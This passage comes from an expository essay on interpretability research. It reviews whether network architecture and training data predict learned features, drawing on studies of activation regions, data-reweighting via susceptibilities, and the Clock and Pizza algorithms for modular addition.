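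The user still has to decide what counts as close enough. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a strict threshold gave 20,295 regions and a loose one gave 203. But with the threshold fixed, one can compare different kinds of text. Rumbelow did this for conversations, school mathematics problems and programming exercises:

| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | Chat | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58 | 50 | 44 |
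| 12 | 73 | 62 | 42 |
| 20 | 89 | 54 | 42 |

At layer 20, chat occupies more than twice as many regions as code. Because the model's weights are the same in every cell, the table shows how much of the network each kind of text reaches, not what the network would have become if it had trained on less varied text. The difference therefore doesn't support the inputs view. Rumbelow also cautions that the number of regions may not measure how complex a domain is. One reason for caution is that shorter texts give smaller batches, which are more likely to contain nothing new and so trigger the stopping rule.

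Regions are also different from features. If each activation combines one of five colours, one of two languages and one of three grammatical roles, there are ten features, but a fine enough partition would have 30 regions, one for each combination.

A more relevant comparison runs the same prompts through models before and after instruction tuning, the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Rumbelow took 1,176 harmful requests and as many harmless ones, and measured what share of the harmful requests fell in regions with no harmless ones. The highest share in any layer of Gemma-2-2B rose from 23% before tuning to 99% after. Tuned layers tended to have more regions, which makes separation easier, but the gap remained between layers with similar numbers of regions (23% with 49 regions before tuning, 54% with 57 after).

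So further training reorganised the activations while the architecture stayed the same, but the result differed between models. Harmful requests fell into 37 fairly large regions in the tuned Gemma model and 91 smaller ones in a tuned Llama model with almost the same total number of regions. We can't attribute this difference to the inputs alone, because tuning changes both the data and what training rewards, and the two models have different architectures.

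### Choosing data to produce a structure

The most direct test of the inputs view is to pick an internal structure, then change the training data to produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026) tried this in *Patterning* using susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a network respond to small changes in the data.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, had already measured susceptibilities in a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and eight attention heads per layer. An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens. To find one head's susceptibility to a token, they made many small random changes to that head's weights and checked whether the changes that harmed the model's overall predictions also made that token less likely. If so, the head probably helps to predict the token, and the susceptibility is negative. If those changes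 made the token more likely, the head was lowering the token's probability, and the susceptibility is positive.

Each token in its context gets 16 numbers, one per head. When Wang and colleagues plotted these in two dimensions, different kinds of token, such as digits and the beginnings and ends of words, occupied different areas. They also found a group that nobody had looked for, a "fin" of spaces and line breaks ordered by how many other spaces and line breaks came just before them. Four copies of the model, trained from different starting weights and with the data in a different order, gave similar plots.

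Susceptibilities also predict what would happen if training put slightly more weight on a given token. If $dh$ lists small changes in the weighting of the data and $d\mu$ lists the resulting changes in the measured structures, then

$$d\mu = \chi\, dh, \qquad dh = \chi^{+}\, d\mu_{\text{target}},$$

where $\chi$ is the table of susceptibilities and $\chi^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, which picks the smallest change in the data that achieves the target, if one exists. Suppose that more weight on sample 1 raises structure A by 2 and leaves B alone, while more weight on sample 2 raises both by 1. To raise B by 1 without affecting A, one would add one unit of sample 2 and remove half a unit of sample 1.

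Wang and Murfet first targeted induction heads, which continue a sequence from earlier in the text. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to these heads, mostly in repeated phrases. They then retrained the model with these tokens given 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their normal weight, training four models at each weight. With no weight, induction heads hardly formed. With extra weight, they formed sooner. Models trained with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, whereas those trained with four times the weight often had three, even though the architecture was identical.

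A model trained without repeated phrases doesn't learn to repeat them, which may not seem surprising. But the reweighting that removed these tokens had the side effect of changing how the heads responded to numbers and word endings.

They also edited the text by hand. Replacing runs of spaces with single spaces broke up the fin, and replacing many closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 produced a new fin, ordered by the number of preceding brackets. However, they plotted the new fin using the edited text, which has far more long runs of brackets than the original. Some of the new fin may therefore come from the inputs used for the plot, as with the region counts for chat and code. Plotting the original model on the edited text would show whether it does.

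### Steering between two algorithms

A harder test involved two algorithms that fit the same data perfectly. Wang and Murfet trained transformers to judge whether sequences of parentheses were correctly nested. They left out of the training set every incorrectly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, such as "))((". A network could therefore get every training example right by either checking the nesting or just comparing the two counts. Testing it on the omitted sequences shows which it does, because a network that checks nesting rejects them and one that compares counts accepts them.

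They steered the choice with the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely a solution's weights must be set. For two solutions with equal loss, Bayesian statistics favours the one with the lower coefficient. Ignoring smaller terms, the odds in its favour after $n$ training examples are $n^{\Delta\lambda}$ to 1, where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference between the coefficients. A difference of 0.5 gives odds of 100 to 1 after 10,000 examples. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian sampling, so the claim that it follows these odds is a hypothesis.

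Based on the susceptibilities, two kinds of sequence should affect the two coefficients differently. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and tend to close parentheses before opening them. Both algorithms reject both kinds, so adding them to the training set leaves it consistent with either algorithm.

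They retrained 100 models on each version of the data and scored them on the omitted sequences. A model that checks nesting scores 1, and a model that compares counts scores 0. The average score was 0.31 with the original data. Adding almost nested sequences reduced it to 0.004, and all 100 models compared counts. Adding almost equal sequences raised it to 0.50.

The almost nested sequences worked as planned, raising the coefficient for checking nesting and leaving the other nearly unchanged. The almost equal sequences should have raised the coefficient for comparing counts, but they lowered both coefficients, especially the one for checking nesting. The models therefore moved in the intended direction, but not for the predicted reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for the method, which assumes very small changes.

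These experiments are strong evidence that inputs can determine which algorithm a network learns, at least in small models. But models trained on the same original data also learned different algorithms, even though they differed only in their starting weights and the order of the examples. The greater difficulty for an auditor is that Wang and Murfet could choose the right data only after they knew which two algorithms were possible and had trained networks of each kind on which to measure the susceptibilities.

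## Modular addition as a test on a tiny network

Wang and Murfet could steer networks between two algorithms only because they already knew both. Researchers know even more about how networks learn modular addition, which is adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, $p$ is 12 and 9 + 5 is 2. Because the task is so small and well studied, researchers can use it to test all three views.

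In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It had a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. It received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 6 comes after 5. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

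The size and inputs of this network are little help in predicting what it will learn. It has about 227,000 weights, so at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it could store about 800,000 bits. A list of all 12,769 answers takes only about 87,000 bits, which leaves plenty of room to memorise them. Counting how often inputs appear together doesn't help either, because every number appears equally often with every other in the full table, and the structure is in the answers, as with the pairs of cities.

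### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network represents numbers as waves. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, let $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The network places the number $a$ on a circle at the angle $\theta_a = w_k a$, by turning it into the coordinates $\cos\theta_a$ and $\sin\theta_a$. Its attention heads and neurons then combine the waves for $a$ and $b$ into waves for their sum:

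$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,$$

$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c) = \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)\cos\theta_c + \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\sin\theta_c.$$

This last step is linear, because $\cos\theta_c$ and $\sin\theta_c$ are fixed weights for each answer. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct remainder. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113 from large sums, because subtracting 113 turns the point through complete circles, back to the same position.

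One frequency would be enough in principle, but it produces near ties. For $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because $14 \times 8 = 112$ is almost exactly 113. For $k = 35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network adds the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and the wrong one scores 1.4.

### Removing the waves

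A sum of cosines at these five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. To test whether the network depends on these waves, which a good fit alone can't show, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the outputs. Removing any of the five raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%.

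Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing their activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy. The output scores depended on just ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

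### What changes from run to run

Networks with other starting weights also learned waves, but at different frequencies. With the same settings, one network used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. The number of frequencies varied less:

| Layers | Modulus | Regularisation | Runs | Frequencies used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | weight decay | 5 | 3–5 |
| 2 | 113 | weight decay | 5 | 3–5 |
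| 1 | 109 | weight decay | 5 | 4–5 |
| 1 | 53 | stronger weight decay | 5 | 3–4 |
| 1 | 113 | dropout | 6 | 5–9 |

Adding a second layer did not change the range of frequency counts, and halving the modulus changed it very little. Networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay used more frequencies, although some of them were slightly less accurate. An auditor who had seen a few of these runs could reasonably guess how many frequencies the next network would use.

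No one could work out which frequencies the network would use, though, because the task doesn't favor any of them when the training data is the full table. If we rename every number $a$ as $3a$ modulo 113, the addition table is still correct, since $3a + 3b = 3(a+b)$, but every wave has a different frequency. Only the starting weights, or the random choice of training pairs, can make the network favor some frequencies over others.

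Whether the waves appear also depends on the training settings. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the network memorised its training pairs and never learned to add new ones. With weight decay, it memorised them in about 1,400 steps, then built up the waves over the next 8,000 steps while its performance on new pairs stayed poor. That performance suddenly improved only as the network discarded what it had memorised. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. There was no delay when the training data contained at least 60% of all pairs, and with 20% or less the network hadn't generalised after 40,000 steps.

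Barez and colleagues describe a theory by Varma and colleagues (2023) in which a memorising circuit and a generalising one compete, and weight decay favours the more efficient one. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", where a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on too little data. But Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive measures of a mechanism's development from its finished form and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Researchers who do this have to understand the trained network before they can track how the mechanism formed.

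### Two ways to add 9 and 5

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks with circular representations can add in a second way. They called the method above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Both are easiest to follow modulo 12 with a frequency of 1, where neighbouring numbers are 30 degrees apart on the circle, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150.

The Clock adds the angles. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, and the number at 60 degrees is 2.

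The Pizza averages the two points instead. The coordinates of 9 are $(0, -1)$ and those of 5 are $(-0.87, 0.5)$, so the average is $(-0.43, -0.25)$. This point lies inside the circle, at a distance of 0.5 from the centre and an angle of 210 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, which again is 2. In general, if $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the two points,

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

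The average therefore points at half the summed angle, or in the opposite direction if the first cosine is negative. Doubling the angle gives the same result in both cases, because the 180-degree difference becomes a full turn.

The Clock has to multiply the waves for $a$ by the waves for $b$, but the Pizza needs only addition and absolute values. Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The difference $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, so for the average $(x, y)$ above, the Pizza can use $|x| - |y| = 0.43 - 0.25 = 0.18$ as the first coordinate of the doubled angle. A similar formula, $(|x+y| - |x-y|)/\sqrt2$, gives 0.35 as the second. The point $(0.18, 0.35)$ is at about 63 degrees, so the nearest number is still 2.

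### Numbers on opposite sides

The average gets closer to the centre as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, which weakens the Pizza's signal. The signal disappears when they are six apart. For example, 9 is at $(0, -1)$ and 3 is at $(0, 1)$, so they average to zero. 8 and 2 also average to zero, even though 8 + 2 is 10 modulo 12 and 9 + 3 is 0. With this circle alone, a Pizza network can't distinguish the six opposite pairs, so it needs circles with other frequencies.

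At a frequency of 2, neighbouring numbers are 60 degrees apart, and 9 and 3 are both at 180 degrees, so their average is as far from the centre as possible. But doubling its angle gives 0 degrees, where both 0 and 6 are. This tie between 0 and 6 occurs at every even frequency. Odd frequencies put 9 and 3 on opposite sides of the circle again.

Zhong and colleagues found an arrangement in trained networks that also breaks this tie. The network adds a second circle with twice the frequency of the first, and favours the answer on the first circle that lies opposite the second circle's average, without doubling the average's angle. For 9 and 3, the average on the second circle is at 180 degrees, and the correct answer, 0, is opposite it at 0 degrees on the first circle. For 8 and 2, the average is at 120 degrees, and the correct answer, 10, is opposite it at 300 degrees.

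Their networks added modulo 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but nearly opposite pairs still give only a weak signal. When they kept only the main circle in one Pizza network's embedding, the network added 33% of the pairs correctly. Its accuracy was 91% with three circles and 100% with six.

### What decides between the Clock and the Pizza

An attention head multiplies what it reads from each number by an attention weight. If that weight also depends on the numbers, the head can produce the products the Clock uses. If all attention weights are constant, the head only adds, and the remaining computation has to happen in the ReLUs.

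Zhong and colleagues varied this gradually by replacing the attention weights $M$ with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J,$$

where every entry of $J$ is 1. The number $\alpha$, which they call the attention rate, is 1 for ordinary attention and 0 for constant attention. Among networks with circular embeddings, those with a low attention rate usually learned the Pizza and those with a high one usually learned the Clock. The change came at a higher attention rate in wider networks. Their explanation is that the ReLU layer becomes more capable as the network gets wider, while each attention weight remains a single number.

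So the architecture can predict the algorithm here, but the kind of operation matters as well as the size. The prediction isn't certain. At a width of 1,024, Zhong and colleagues needed several tries to get a Pizza network with ordinary attention. The prediction also covers only a minority of their networks, because circular embeddings appeared in 34% of the accurate one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future work.

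These low percentages may underestimate how many networks used waves. An embedding counted as circular only if it varied almost purely as a single wave along each of its four main directions. A network that combined two frequencies along one of these directions could fail this test even if all its features were waves.

### Deriving the waves from the task

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked whether the waves follow from the task and the training objective. They studied a network with one hidden layer, where each neuron contributes

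$$(u_a + v_b)^2\, w_c$$

to the score of answer $c$. The weights $u_a$, $v_b$ and $w_c$ belong to the two inputs and the answer. Squaring the sum gives the term $2u_a v_b$, so a neuron can multiply its inputs.

The margin is the correct answer's score minus the highest wrong one, for the pair of inputs where this difference is smallest. Larger weights would increase it automatically, so they compared networks with the same overall weight size. They first averaged the difference over all inputs and wrong answers, and showed that each neuron's share is proportional to

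$$\sum_{j \ne 0} \hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j),$$

where $\hat u(j)$ measures how strongly the wave of frequency $j$ is present in the weights $u$. Each term multiplies three strengths, so a neuron does best by putting all its weight into a single frequency. Suppose all three strengths are 1 at one frequency, which gives a product of 1. If the neuron divides the same squared weight equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71, and the two products add up to only 0.71.

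The network as a whole does best when it uses every frequency. If we add the cosine scores for all frequencies from 1 to $(p-1)/2$, the correct answer gets $(p-1)/2$, which is 56 for $p = 113$, and every wrong answer gets exactly −½. Morwani and colleagues proved that every maximum-margin network with at least $4(p-1)$ neurons has one frequency per neuron and uses every frequency at least once. The networks they trained with squared activations closely matched this. In networks with ReLUs and ordinary weight decay, most neurons came close to having a single frequency.

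The theorem assumes that the network has squared activations and no biases, that the training data include all $p^2$ pairs, and that a particular penalty on the weights shrinks toward zero. An earlier theorem then guarantees that the best possible solution approaches the maximum margin, but not that gradient descent finds it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) raises the same concern about waves, that training may not produce them even though they can solve the task. It tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data that drive gradient descent, in order to predict the structure of the weights before training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also follows two-layer networks from their training dynamics to the final solution.

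The theorem is limited evidence that features can be predicted, for two reasons. First, Morwani and colleagues derived the waves after Nanda and colleagues had already found them, so the waves weren't predicted in advance. Second, the transformers' features had the form given by the theorem but used only three to five frequencies, while the theorem, which applies to a simpler network, requires all 56.

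### How many frequencies are enough

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) traced this difference to the architecture in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. The number of frequencies a network used was about half the modulus when it had one hidden layer and received each number as a separate input. It was far smaller when the network learned an embedding for each number or had a second hidden layer. So a deeper network can have fewer features than a shallow one trained on the same data.

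They also proved how many randomly chosen frequencies are enough to separate the correct answer from all wrong ones. Let $m$ be the number of frequencies and $n$ the modulus, and give every frequency the same weight, so that the correct answer scores $m$. With probability at least $\rho$, every wrong answer scores at least $\delta m$ less if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

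For $n = 113$ and a probability of one half, four frequencies guarantee a gap of a tenth of the top score. This agrees well with the transformers only because we chose a tenth, since a gap of half the top score would require twelve frequencies. The formula is more useful for predicting how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus. For the smaller gap, a modulus ten times larger needs only about two more. McCracken and colleagues found this logarithmic growth in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler ones, for both prime and composite moduli.

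### One algorithm or several

McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks use versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. Suppose we want 4 + 7 modulo 12, and know that the answer leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. Of the numbers from 0 to 11, only 2, 5, 8 and 11 meet the first condition, and only 3, 7 and 11 meet the second. The answer is 11 because it is the only number in both lists.

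A prime number such as 113 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but a wave can produce a similar list. At frequency 14, the wave is near its peak for the correct answer and for numbers 8 or 16 away from it. McCracken and colleagues call such a list an approximate coset. Each frequency gives a different list, and adding up the scores picks out the one number on all of them. In their account, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of producing these lists.

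*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly argues that the networks tend to arrange their output scores in the same way, but that their intermediate layers differ in how the waves for the two inputs line up.

Whether two networks work the same way therefore depends on how much detail we use to describe them. Networks that differ only in their starting weights use different frequencies. Clock and Pizza networks both use circles but combine the two numbers differently. At the most general level, all of these networks use several waves to narrow down the answer. The level of detail also affects the dispute over whether separately trained networks converge.

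The approximate-coset description is specific enough to exclude some networks, such as one that memorised the table or one that added the two numbers and subtracted 113 when necessary. But it leaves out details that an auditor might need. An auditor who knew only that Pizza and Clock networks both use approximate cosets couldn't predict how each behaves when all but one circle is removed. The Pizza network then fails completely for certain differences between the two numbers, while the Clock network's accuracy doesn't depend on the difference.

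### Binary addition with 422 parameters

Casey Primozic recorded an expectation about an even smaller network that turned out to be wrong, in *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*. It describes networks that add two 8-bit numbers and drop any overflow, which is addition modulo 256. The smallest successful one had 422 parameters and three layers, with 12, 10 and 8 neurons.

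Primozic expected the network to work like a standard adding circuit, which computes one binary digit at a time and carries to the next. A carry can pass through all eight digits, as in 11111111 + 00000001, so a network that did the same might need at least eight layers.

The trained network added the numbers without carrying. In each first-layer neuron, the weights roughly doubled from one binary digit to the next over some of the digits, and were usually the same for both inputs. This made the neuron's weighted sum proportional to the sum of the two numbers, or of parts of them. Electronic circuits use the same method to convert digital signals into voltages. The activation function then turned the sum into a wave. This works because each binary digit switches between 0 and 1 at regular intervals as a number increases. The last digit changes at every step, and the one before it at every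 second step. The later layers combined the waves and flattened them into clear values for 0 and 1.

The waves were partly built into the architecture. Primozic had designed the first layer's activation function for logical operations, and it looks like one cycle of a flattened sine wave. Replacing it with an actual sine gave much the same solution. Primozic also rounded many weights during training to make the pattern easier to see. The reported check covered 32,385 pairs of numbers, about half of the 65,536 possible ordered pairs.

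We can firmly predict from the network's size that it must have learned a rule if it adds correctly. A table of all the answers, treated as an arbitrary list, would take 524,288 bits, and 422 parameters can't store that many even at 32 bits each. But the parameter count doesn't determine which rule it learned, and counting the layers in the obvious circuit led to the wrong prediction.

### From tiny networks to large ones

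Researchers who study tiny networks often face the objection that large models may work differently. They usually respond by comparing a tiny network to a laboratory mouse. Medical researchers learn a great deal from mice, even though drugs that work in mice often fail in people. With a tiny network, researchers can trace the whole computation, change any part of it and train hundreds of copies, which would be impractical with a large language model.

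This objection is weaker against counterexamples. One-layer transformers that learn different frequencies are enough to refute the claim that architecture and inputs always determine a network's features. A narrower claim about large models could still be true, but it would need its own evidence.

Positive results are harder to transfer to larger models. Modular addition is a single task with an exact symmetry, and researchers can list every input and its correct answer. Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models solve harder tasks with more and bigger circuits, and that even their small network took a lot of manual work to analyse. Morwani and colleagues could start from the addition table, but nobody has a similar description of everything a language model must do.

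Some results don't transfer even between tiny networks. Judging from a one-layer network with separate inputs for each number, adding modulo 113 would take 56 frequencies, but three to five are enough when the network learns its own embeddings. The use of waves transferred much better than the number of frequencies. Language models can arrange the months in a circle, which gives some support for expecting similar shapes in larger networks. But the circle can come from word statistics alone, so it doesn't show that the models use it to add.
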